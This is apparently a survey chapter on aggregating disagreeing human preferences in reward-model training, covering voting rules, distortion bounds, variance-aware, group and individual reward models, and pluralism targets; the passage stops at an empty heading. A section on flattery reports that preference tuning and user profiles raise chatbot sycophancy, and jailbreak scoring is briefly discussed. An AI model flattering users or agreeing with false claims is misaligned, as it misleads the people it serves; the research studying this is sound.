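The reward model is wrong about which of A and B most people prefer, even though the developer trained it on everyone's preferences. One score per answer cannot match all three percentages, so training fits their averages.

Merging would have produced a different winner. A developer who takes a majority vote on each pair before training records A as better than both B and C. The ranking then follows voting theory's Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests each one wins, so A comes first.

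B has a good claim to win because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favors broadly acceptable answers over those with narrower majority support. Critics object that it also favors bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the same tendency as "smoothing over sharp disagreement".

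More troubling, the result depends on C, which is nobody's favorite. Without C, A would beat B 60 to 40. With C included, B gets the highest score if C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers, and A does if it makes up less. A language model writes the answers that annotators compare, so the ranking can change just because the model produced many paraphrases of a bad answer. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-duplicates especially likely in language models, which can express one answer in many slightly different ways.

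Developers can change the rule by reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites work by Hollender and Kraiczy in which a reweighted loss respects the majority's ranking whenever the head-to-head results form a consistent one, which in the example is A, B, C. But no single score can represent a cycle of majority preferences. If three equal groups rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Standard training gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

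### When the minority cares more

Votes can also mislead because some people care much more about the result than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on everyone's preferences teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less often. This slightly improves the advice for most users, but low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

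Suppose 80% of the users have high incomes. If reading about the grants lowers the benefit to each of them by 1 point and raises it for each low-income student by 10, mentioning the grants adds an average of 1.2 points per user. But a reward model trained on all the labels would score the answer that leaves them out higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. The developer gets the worse result despite keeping every label, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them.

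Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Standard training does recover it if people's differences from the average follow the same random pattern for every answer. Momentary errors of judgement might produce such a pattern, but an issue like Pell Grants is unlikely to, because the disagreement concerns one particular type of answer.

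They also tested the theory with artificial data. Each option had a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their number to everybody. Options above 0.8 were divisive, worth twice their number to half the population and nothing to the other half. Every option's average value therefore equaled its number, so the divisive options were the best on average. But the learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which ranks the divisive options alongside options worth only about 0.35 to 0.45.

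Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous because it could cater to whichever group has the most extreme ones. They instead propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer, which would at least show that people differ.

### The incentive to misreport

The Borda count gives annotators a reason to lie. In the example with three answers, the 60% who favor A get B, their second choice. If there are 100 annotators and 21 of those 60 still rank A first but claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda count falls from 70% to 59.5%, and A wins with 60%. The other 40 annotators can't offset this by lying too, because they already rank B first and A last.

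Siththaranjan and colleagues take the general point from voting theory, where this weakness of the Borda count is well known. Using a different voting rule would not entirely remove it. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any non-random voting rule under which at least three options can win either rewards misreporting in some situation or lets one person decide the outcome.

Deliberate misreporting requires more knowledge than most paid annotators have. They usually see scattered pairs of answers and don't know how others are voting or which answers are in contention. The risk is greater when a company trains on feedback from its own users, who can organize, or when members of a panel with authority over a chatbot's behavior know what they are deciding. Checks for careless work would not catch deliberate misreporting, since a person can give the same false answer twice.

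### How much average benefit is lost

The examples so far show that standard training can choose badly, but not how badly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by adapting a concept from voting theory. Each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each answer. A method's distortion is

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility that the method achieves

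for whichever population makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

The analysis gives each user their own Bradley–Terry curve. A user chooses answer x over answer y with probability 1 / (1 + e^−β(utility of x − utility of y)), where β measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. If someone picks a worthless answer over an ideal one 1% of the time, β is ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. These mistakes give the totals some information about the strength of preferences, because people who care a lot choose consistently while people who barely care choose almost at random.

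Pairwise votes can hide how much users value an answer. Suppose 10% of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer, while the other 90% get nothing from A and about 0.05 from each of the others. When β is 4.6, the minority's strong preferences balance the majority's weak ones, and every comparison splits 50–50. A's average utility is 0.10 and the others' is 0.043, but the votes don't show this difference. If each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, any method will almost certainly fail to choose A. No method can therefore guarantee a distortion below about 2.34, even with unlimited users.

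Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed, achieves this best possible guarantee. It sets up a game between two versions of the language model instead of scoring answers. Each version produces an answer, and the one whose answer more people prefer wins. Training looks for a version that no rival can beat on average, among all those close enough to the starting model. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

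Gölz and colleagues compared its distortion with that of standard training. For large β, the results are roughly:

| Setting | Standard training | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| The language model can change freely | At least β, at most a multiple of β² | β/2 |
| It must stay close to the starting model | Can grow exponentially with β | β/2 |
| It must stay close, and the two answers in a pair are not chosen independently | No upper limit | β/2 |

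When β is 4.6 and the language model can change freely, Nash learning guarantees users at least 43% of the best possible average utility. The proven guarantee for standard training is 18%, although its true worst case may be better.

The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the answers being compared and the answers the starting model writes. Suppose most comparisons involve an answer C that the starting model almost never writes, and the requirement to stay close to that model prevents training from teaching it to write C. Training then has to choose between A and B, whose scores come almost entirely from comparisons with C. A tiny group that strongly prefers B can push B's score above A's, even though nearly everyone would get more from A. A developer who reuses comparisons of another model's answers is more exposed to this problem than one who collects comparisons of the current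 model's own answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly standard training can do when the comparisons match what the starting model writes.

They give a similar warning about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranked language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. The top model might be much less useful to the average user than another model on the list, and the ranking may depend on which models the site pairs most often.

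These are worst cases, so a smaller distortion does not mean that Nash learning does better for every population. In the example with rankings A, B, C and B, C, A, Nash learning would always give answer A if the language model could change freely, because A wins every head-to-head contest. Standard training would choose B, which might well have the higher average utility. In the example with a cycle, Nash learning would give A, B and C a third of the time each, but it doesn't generally give a minority its share of the answers. High average utility doesn't guarantee fairness either, because a method can achieve it while serving one group badly. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility necessary but not sufficient, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) has since examined guarantees for separate groups.

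### An experiment with five ways of handling disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment on whether to merge or keep disagreement, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and each person rated five chatbot responses to prompts about gender. The participants used a five-point scale to rate each response on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. The responses came from a model without safety training, so that some would be offensive. About three people rated each response, and they disagreed about 85% of the time.

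The researchers then prepared the 5,475 toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven small open models with DPO. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1. The label counts here follow from the 1,761 responses and the rate of disagreement:

| Treatment of the ratings | Labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
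| Average the ratings of each response and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take a majority vote, breaking ties at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Keep one annotator's rating of each response | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses with unanimous ratings | About 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement "carries meaningful signal" and that majority voting weakens training by suppressing minority perspectives.

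The unmerged set was also about three times as large, and the comparison was not repeated with sets of equal size. The other rows help separate the two explanations. Averaging and majority vote both produced one label per response, but averaging achieved 45% more reduction and did about as well as keeping every label. Most of the gain therefore does not require having more labels or keeping them separate.

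Majority vote probably did badly because it suits a five-point scale poorly. Three annotators can easily give three different ratings, and the "majority" label is then one of the three picked at random. This would explain why majority vote did hardly better than keeping a single annotator's rating. Averaging uses all three ratings and the distances between them. A developer who believed that every response had one true level of toxicity would also average the ratings, to reduce error, so the result is compatible with a single ground truth.

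The similar results for averaging and for keeping everything are also consistent with the analysis of the loss. DPO fits one implicit score to all the comparisons, which in effect averages them even when the developer has not. The unanimous set did worst, but it had only about a twentieth as many labels as the full set, so its poor result is weak evidence that consensus suppresses minority views. A fairer test would compare training on a random third of the responses, with all their ratings, to training on the majority vote for the full 1,761. The label counts are only a rough guide because the researchers had to turn the ratings into pairs of preferred and rejected responses before training.

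A related comparison supports recording how strongly people feel. Training on the five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 when the researchers collapsed the ratings to three points and 0.198 when they collapsed them to two. The two-point version also left out neutral ratings, so here too some of the difference may come from having less data.

Lower toxicity is a poor measure of pluralism, whatever caused the reduction. A chatbot that refused to answer anything would score very well. GPT-4o-mini applied one definition of toxicity to every response and gave each a single score. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with the automated scores about 85% of the time. That is some evidence that the scores match expert opinion, but not that they reflect the views of different groups.

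A less toxic model is not necessarily a more pluralistic one. In the study, the odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower for men than for women, and models trained only on women's ratings became less toxic than models trained only on men's, by 0.035. A developer could therefore lower toxicity by ignoring every man in the study, which would not make the model more pluralistic. To find out whether keeping all the ratings served more people, the researchers would have to show the trained models' responses to new men and women and ask each group what it thought of them.

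## Reward models that represent disagreement

To represent disagreement, a reward model must output more than a single score for an answer. It could output the range of people's scores, a score for each group of people, or a score for each person. The more of the disagreement a design keeps, the more its developers must know about their annotators.

### A range of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two models that predict how much people's scores for an answer vary. One assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and predicts its mean μ and standard deviation σ (the variance is σ²). The chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is then

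P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose A and B have means of 2 and 1, and standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8. The fraction is then 1, so the model predicts that 84% of people prefer A. If the standard deviations were three times as large, the fraction would be 1/3 and the prediction 63%. A Bradley–Terry model could express the closer vote only by moving the two scores together. Training fits the predictions to the annotators' choices in the same way as for that model.

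The other model predicts the probability of each score on a fixed list:

P(A over B) = Σ p(score i for A) × p(score j for B), for all i greater than j, plus half of the same sum for i = j

This version can represent an answer that half of people love and half hate, whereas a bell curve would put most ratings in the middle.

Both formulas treat a person's scores for A and B as independent, which is unrealistic when the answers are similar. Someone who dislikes one long, formal answer will probably dislike another. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a correlation ρ to the mean-and-variance model, so that the difference between the two scores has the variance

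σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB

If both standard deviations are 1, the standard deviation of the difference is 1.41 when ρ is 0 and 0.45 when ρ is 0.9. When ρ is high, people can disagree widely about how good the answers are and still mostly agree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues set ρ during training from the share of annotators who called the pair a tie.

They also used the strength of each preference. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. They trained the model to predict the share of annotators who chose each of these options. For HelpSteer2, where annotators had rated each answer separately, Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict a soft label, the share of annotators who would give each rating from 1 to 5.

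### How well the models detect divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested these models on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They measured preference accuracy, which is how often a model gives the higher reward to the answer an annotator chose. They also measured how well each model detects pairs on which some annotators significantly preferred answer A and others significantly preferred answer B. Such pairs make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

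The sign that annotators were divided differed by model. For a single-score model, it was a small gap between the rewards. For a mean-and-variance model, it was a small gap between the means relative to the standard deviations. For the classifier, it was a high predicted share of both 1s and 5s.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures detection. It is the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen undivided one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

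| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, merged labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, original version | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, with correlation and strength | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
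| Rating classifier | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The Bradley–Terry models detected pairs that divided annotators no better than chance, and training on all the labels did not help. Two much larger public reward models did no better on MultiPref, with AUROCs of 0.494 and 0.400. The mean-and-variance model with correlation and strength predicted preferences as accurately as merged-label training and detected divided pairs better. The classifier was the best detector on HelpSteer2, though it was slightly less accurate at predicting preferences.

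These gains are modest. Suppose a developer uses the better mean-and-variance model to flag enough MultiPref pairs to catch half of the divided ones. If the disagreement scores of divided pairs and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, the developer will also flag about 34% of the other pairs. Only about 15% of the flagged pairs will be divided, compared with 11% of all pairs. By the same calculation, about 23% of the pairs flagged by the classifier on HelpSteer2 will be divided, compared with 15% of all pairs. Either model might help a developer choose which pairs to send to more annotators, but both are much too unreliable to replace those annotators.

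### Why choices alone do not determine the variance

Part of the difficulty is that choices between two answers cannot determine the means and variances, even with unlimited data, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves. In the example with means of 2 and 1, multiplying both means and both standard deviations by ten leaves the fraction at 1 and the prediction at 84%. Adding the same constant to both means also leaves the fraction and the prediction unchanged.

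Applying the same rescaling to every answer would do little harm, because the answers would keep their order. But annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt could have its own scale and the model would fit the choices equally well. A developer then can't compare variances across prompts to find the most contested ones. The formula also contains only the sum of the two variances, so a developer can't tell from one pair of answers which of them divides people. A neural network can narrow the possibilities by applying what it learns from one prompt to similar ones. Even so, when Fang and colleagues trained a plain mean-and-variance model, its predicted means and standard deviations remained strongly correlated.

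Their solution is to collect two extra yes-or-no labels, which they call anchors, for individual answers. One records whether the answer is better than a low threshold τ1, and the other whether it is better than a high threshold τ2. Let z1 and z2 be the points on a standard bell curve below which lie the shares of people who say yes to each question. Then

σ = (τ2 − τ1) / (z1 − z2)

μ = τ1 + σ × z1

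Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people place an answer above the low threshold and 16% above the high one, z1 is 1 and z2 is −1, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the shares for a second answer are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. The two answers are equally good on average, but people disagree more about the second. Training minimizes the usual loss on the comparisons plus a weighted loss on the anchors.

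Using preference strength, as Zhang and colleagues do, probably helps for a similar reason, since the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.5 set a scale for the difference between two answers. The original version, which ignored ties and strength, did worse on both measures.

Fang and colleagues trained several reward models on MultiPref and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark. The anchored models got between 78% and 82% of comparisons right, compared with 72% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels and 73% for a mean-and-variance model without anchors. On another benchmark, PPE-P, one anchored model scored 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley–Terry model's 59.3%. With other training data, anchors usually improved accuracy on both benchmarks.

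However, existing preference datasets rarely include anchor labels, so Fang and colleagues had a stronger reward model or an AI judge score each answer, and converted the score into the two labels. The proof assumes that the labels vary as people's opinions do, but a single model's score doesn't reflect any disagreement between people. The better accuracy may come largely from the stronger model's knowledge, and it is not evidence that the predicted variance matches human disagreement. A developer who wants the variance to match could ask several annotators whether each answer is acceptable and whether it is excellent. The Malaysian study's marks for acceptable answers would already serve as the lower anchor.

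### What the predicted variance mixes together

Even a correctly estimated variance doesn't show why scores vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but that the reward model isn't given. This includes who the annotator is, what instructions they had, information they had that the model lacked, and momentary errors of judgement.

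To measure its effect across a dataset, they calculate

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average predicted variance)

An r² of 1 would mean that the answers explain all the variation in scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's data, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. With the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when they combined the two without labeling which was which. It fell because the combined data mixed two sets of instructions, so a developer would have been wrong to attribute the extra variance to a clash of values among the annotators.

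A developer who has stored the instructions can give them to the model as input, which removes that source of variance. The remaining variance is still not linked to individual annotators, so the developer cannot tell from it whether the people who dislike one answer also dislike another.

### Training a cautious chatbot

A developer can use the variance to train a chatbot to avoid answers that some people would find very bad. Instead of the mean, the reward becomes a low quantile of the predicted scores. For the 1% quantile of a bell curve, it is

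cautious reward = μ − 2.33σ

An answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 scores −1.33. One with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2 scores 0.13, so it ranks higher despite its lower mean.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. They counted how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one:

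| Reward model trained on the combined data | Harmful answer wins | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, using the 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed list of scores, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed list of scores, using the 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Harmful answers to such prompts are often helpful too, so their predicted scores vary widely and the cautious reward penalizes them. Fang and colleagues also found that selecting answers by lower quantiles led to higher scores from one other reward model, which was their measure of answer quality.

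Penalizing variance protects people from answers they would hate, but it can also take away divisive answers that a few people badly need. In the college chatbot example, mentioning Pell Grants raises the average benefit but leaves most users 1 point worse off. The 1% quantile is therefore −1 if the chatbot mentions the grants and 0 if it doesn't, so leaving them out gets the higher cautious reward.

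### A reward for each group

A group model can represent which people dislike an answer, not just how many. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, assume that the population contains several groups, each with its own reward model. They find the groups with expectation-maximization, which, like the Dawid–Skene algorithm, alternates between two steps. It assigns annotators to the reward models that best explain their choices, then refits each reward model to its assigned annotators. The method requires an ID for each annotator but no demographic information. Other groupings may also fit the data, given the proof that choices between two answers cannot identify hidden types of annotator.

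Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that when groups differ, a single reward model must misfit them. The distance between its parameters and those that would suit a particular group is at least

ε × (1 − share of the population in the group) / (4D)

where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and D is a limit on the size of the numbers that describe an answer. For equally distinctive groups, this minimum is 1.8 times as large for one with 10% of the population as for one with 50%.

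The language model then learns to maximize the reward of whichever group is worst off:

objective = lowest average reward of any group − β × distance from the starting model

Suppose answer A is worth 1.0 to a majority of 80% and 0.2 to the minority, while answer B is worth 0.7 to the majority and 0.6 to the minority. A has the higher average, 0.84 against 0.68, but B is better under the max-min objective because its worst-off group gets 0.6, compared with 0.2 under A.

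Chakraborty and colleagues illustrated the problem with film reviews, using a majority group that wanted positive text and a minority group that wanted concise text. A language model trained on a single reward wrote very positive text but did not meet the minority's preference. The researchers had constructed these groups themselves, and real annotators may not divide so clearly. Zhang and colleagues point out that most work on pluralistic reward models has relied on simulated disagreement.

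The max-min objective also compares rewards between groups, but pairwise choices don't show how one group's rewards compare with another's. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but it can change which group appears to be worst off. The developer therefore has to choose a common zero and scale, for example by asking members of every group which answers are acceptable. *MPO* (2025), a paper on a cheaper alternative, describes training on several competing rewards as unstable and expensive.

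### A reward for each person

Most annotators label too few answers for a separate reward model each. Individual models get around this by assuming that people differ mainly in how much weight they give to a few shared qualities. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses a method of this kind by Bose and colleagues called low-rank reward modeling, or LoRe. The reward that person n gets from an answer is

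reward = w₁ × v₁(answer) + w₂ × v₂(answer) + … + wₖ × vₖ(answer)

The components v₁ to vₖ are scores that a network gives to the answer, and they are the same for everybody. Only the weights w₁ to wₖ belong to the person. In matrix form, the table of everyone's rewards is the product of two smaller tables:

R = W × V

W has a row of weights for each person, and V has a column of component scores for each answer. With 1,000 people, 10,000 answers and five components, 55,000 numbers produce all ten million rewards.

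Suppose there are two components. Answer A scores 0.9 and 0.2 on them, and answer B scores 0.3 and 0.7. For a person with weights of 2 and 1, the reward is 2.0 for A and 1.3 for B, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that this person chooses A 67% of the time. For someone with weights of 0.5 and 2, the rewards are 0.85 and 1.55, and the predicted rate is 33%. Training fits the weights and the components together by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss with each person's rewards. To add a person, the developer keeps the components fixed and fits only that person's weights.

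Freedman cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a person's weights. In Freedman's own test, simulated people from three centuries made 20 comparisons each, and the fitted rewards put between 86% and 91% of answer pairs in the right order. This was close to a best case, because the six components were known in advance and the simulated people chose by a weighted sum of exactly those six. A real person, especially one unlike the original annotators, may care about something that none of the components measures, and no choice of weights can then represent it.

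### Results on held-out people

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, compared several individual models on people who had taken no part in training. One dataset was PRISM, in which 1,287 people from around the world had about six conversations each with chatbots. The other had 40 people who compared summaries of Reddit posts. The held-out people first supplied some comparisons of their own (half of their data in PRISM, 50 pairs in the Reddit data), and the models then predicted their remaining choices:

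| Model | Accuracy, PRISM | Accuracy, Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One Bradley–Terry model for everyone | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| Each person as a mix of typical users (PAL) | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| Weighted shared components (LoRe) | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Written description of each person (SynthesizeMe) | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Cai and colleagues' method | 64.9% | 69.0% |

Most individual models barely beat the single model, and some did worse. Cai and colleagues also use weighted components, but they train the starting weights so that they need only a small adjustment to suit a new person. They also give more influence to people whom the model predicts badly. Their method was 0.7 percentage points more accurate than the single model on PRISM and 1.2 points more accurate on Reddit. Using a newer network to describe the answers raised accuracy by about another half point, but that gain doesn't come from personalization.

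The gains may be small partly because people are inconsistent. If people repeat only 68% of their choices, as in the experiment with ChatGPT histories, even a perfect model of each person can predict at most 80% of them. That still leaves room to improve on 65%, although people's consistency may differ between datasets.

Cai and colleagues' model predicted only 38% of choices correctly for the tenth of held-out PRISM users on whom it did worst. This figure exaggerates how poorly the model predicts those users, because selecting the lowest scores also selects scores that are low partly by chance. If the model were right 65% of the time for everyone and each person had a dozen test comparisons, the worst tenth would still average about 40%.

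*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the best test in which people judge their own chatbots. It brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later, and each talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary model, and the second was the same model tuned on everyone's pooled preferences. The third, the personal model, also learned a code for each participant, built from weighted shared components as in LoRe. The fourth was an untuned model with a description of the participant in its prompt.

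| Model | Chosen as best first response | Rating compared with the ordinary model (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on a diverse population's pooled preferences produced three quarters of the improvement in ratings, and adapting to the individual produced the other quarter. Participants would have paid 10 cents a week more for the personal model than for the pooled one. Longer answers explained some of both tuned models' advantage, but the personal model still did better than the ordinary model after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length.

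These averages could hide larger benefits for people with unusual preferences, who have the most to gain. Still, a developer with only a few comparisons per person will probably get most of the benefit from recruiting varied annotators, not from modeling each one. More data per person might change this, and researchers are trying to make up for the shortage. For example, *PerSPL* (2026) describes a model that predicts how each user would judge unlabeled answers and then trains on those predictions. This can extend what the model learned from the user's real choices to new answers, but it can also reinforce early mistakes about the user's preferences.

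Reward models also have much room to improve on other tests. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), no model exceeded 76% accuracy in any domain. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), the scores of trained reward models correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalized answers. The raters agreed only moderately with each other, and they were not the users the answers were written for.

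### The risk of rewarding flattery

A person may choose an answer because it agrees with their opinions. When developers pool preferences, people with other opinions partly cancel out this bias. But a reward model of one person's preferences could learn to reward answers that agree with that person.

Kirk and colleagues found that people reward flattery. A language model graded the chatbots' responses for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and unwarranted praise, on a scale from 1 to 10. Tuning on preferences raised the grade by 0.5 points. Each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a 2.25-point higher rating from participants, after adjusting for length and other traits. But this analysis combined the personal and pooled models, so it is evidence of a danger in preference training generally, not that individual rewards make the danger worse.

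*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared preferred and rejected answers in three large datasets. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries designed to capture diverse values. Much of this preference was for agreeing with correct claims. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, however, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. How much flattery a reward model learns therefore depends heavily on whose preferences the developer collects and how.

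The same study found a clearer effect when a chatbot had information about the user. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. These models had the profile in their prompts but were not trained on the user's choices, so the result is only indirect evidence about individual reward models. It suggests that information about the user is enough to produce some flattery, even when flattery is not rewarded.

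Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, replies that developers can set limits, letting tone, length, format and technical level vary between people while keeping accuracy and safety the same for everyone. She adds that pooled training also shapes people, by imposing the majority's preferences on them. The reply is sound for the many disagreements about length and format, but the limits are hard to enforce because a gentler tone can soften a correction until the user no longer notices it. A developer could add an accuracy component to the reward and weight it equally for everyone, but the learned components have no labels, so one of them could still capture a user's preference for being agreed with.

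A more direct safeguard is for the developer to test each person's reward model on pairs of answers in which one accepts a false claim by the user and the other corrects it. If the individual models give the flattering answer the higher score more often than a pooled model does, personalization has made the problem worse.

### What each design needs and produces

| Design | What the developer needs | What the model outputs |
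|---|---|---|
| Single score | Comparisons, with or without annotators' codes | One reward per answer |
| Mean and variance | Several annotators per pair, and ties, preference strength or anchors to fix the scale | An average reward and its spread, without showing who disagrees |
| Distribution of ratings | Several separate ratings of each answer | The predicted share of people who would give each rating |
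| Group rewards | Annotators' codes, several comparisons per person, a number of groups and a common scale | One reward per answer for each group |
| Individual rewards | Annotators' codes, varied annotators for learning the components, and at least ten or so comparisons from each new person | One reward per answer for each person |

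## Choosing how one AI model should serve people who disagree

A developer who has an accurate reward for every person still has to decide what the chatbot should say. The chatbot could describe several views, adopt the view a user asks for, or vary its answers the way a population's answers vary. Each of these goals needs different labels.

### Three targets for one question

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, named and defined the three targets. A model with Overton pluralism presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", political science's term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model with steerable pluralism faithfully adopts a perspective that someone specifies, such as that of a culture or a school of thought. A model with distributional pluralism gives each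 answer as often as a chosen population does.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the targets by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 45% of residents want to expand them broadly, 35% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current car access. A developer who stores only the most common answer keeps "expand broadly", which most residents did not choose.

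Under Overton pluralism, the chatbot describes all three positions and the reasons for them. Somebody first has to decide which positions are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population agree with it. They suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support. With a minimum of 10%, all three positions qualify, but with 25%, the chatbot would leave out the position of residents who want to keep current access. The developer can then measure what share of the positions in a response are reasonable, and what share of the reasonable positions it includes. If all three positions qualify, a response that presents the first two and a total car ban, which nobody supports, scores two thirds on both measures.

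A chatbot that lists every position may give a fringe view the same standing as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, although they note that language models struggled to do so. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes letting the people concerned judge the answer. As many people as possible on each side should say that it fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage should be the same on both sides. An answer that 70% of each side calls fair would meet the second condition, while one with 95% approval on one side and 50% on the other would not, despite its higher average. The developer still has to define the sides. In the street example, residents who want exemptions could count as a third side or as moderate supporters of expansion.

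For steerable pluralism, Wu and Bodhwani tell the chatbot to put access for people with limited mobility first. A faithful answer would reason from that priority and might recommend exemptions for permit holders. An answer can change with the stated priority and still be unfaithful, because it may rest on a stereotype. That risk is greater when the user asks for the view of a group, such as "disabled residents", than when the user states a priority, because members of the group disagree about streets.

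Distributional pluralism applies to many answers together. If the developer asks the model to choose one position in 1,000 separate conversations, it should choose broad expansion about 450 times, exemptions 350 times and current access 200 times. Total variation distance is half the sum of the gaps between the model's percentages and the residents', and it would be 0.55 for a model that always chose broad expansion. Matching proportions is useful for simulating a population or testing a survey before real people take it. It makes little sense for advising one resident, who would get a position at random. It also conflicts with the Overton target, since a chatbot cannot give only one position and describe all three in the same answer.

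### The labels each target needs

| Target | Labels to collect | When merged labels are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Present the range of answers | The positions people hold, and judgements from different sides about which are reasonable and fairly described | For recording which positions are on the list, once the developer has fixed the minimum support |
| Adopt a chosen perspective | Judgements from people who hold or know that perspective, linked to it by codes | When those people agree, or a written principle settles the answer |
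| Match a population | Separate labels from a representative sample | A single label is never enough, but a soft label is if nobody needs results for smaller groups |

Merged labels are also enough for settled questions, such as how many streets are already car-free. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if an overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds agree with it. The second test is weaker because an overwhelming majority can be wrong about a fact.

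Wu and Bodhwani add that a claim about pluralism has to name the people it refers to. A model can match the population of a country while misrepresenting the residents of one city or one age group. Among the studies they reviewed, 29 named both a target and a group of real people to measure it against, and some used more than one such combination. Of the 38 combinations, 18 concerned distributional pluralism, 16 concerned steerable pluralism, and only 4 concerned Overton pluralism, the target that best fits a chatbot's answer to a contested public question.

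### How varied current models' answers are

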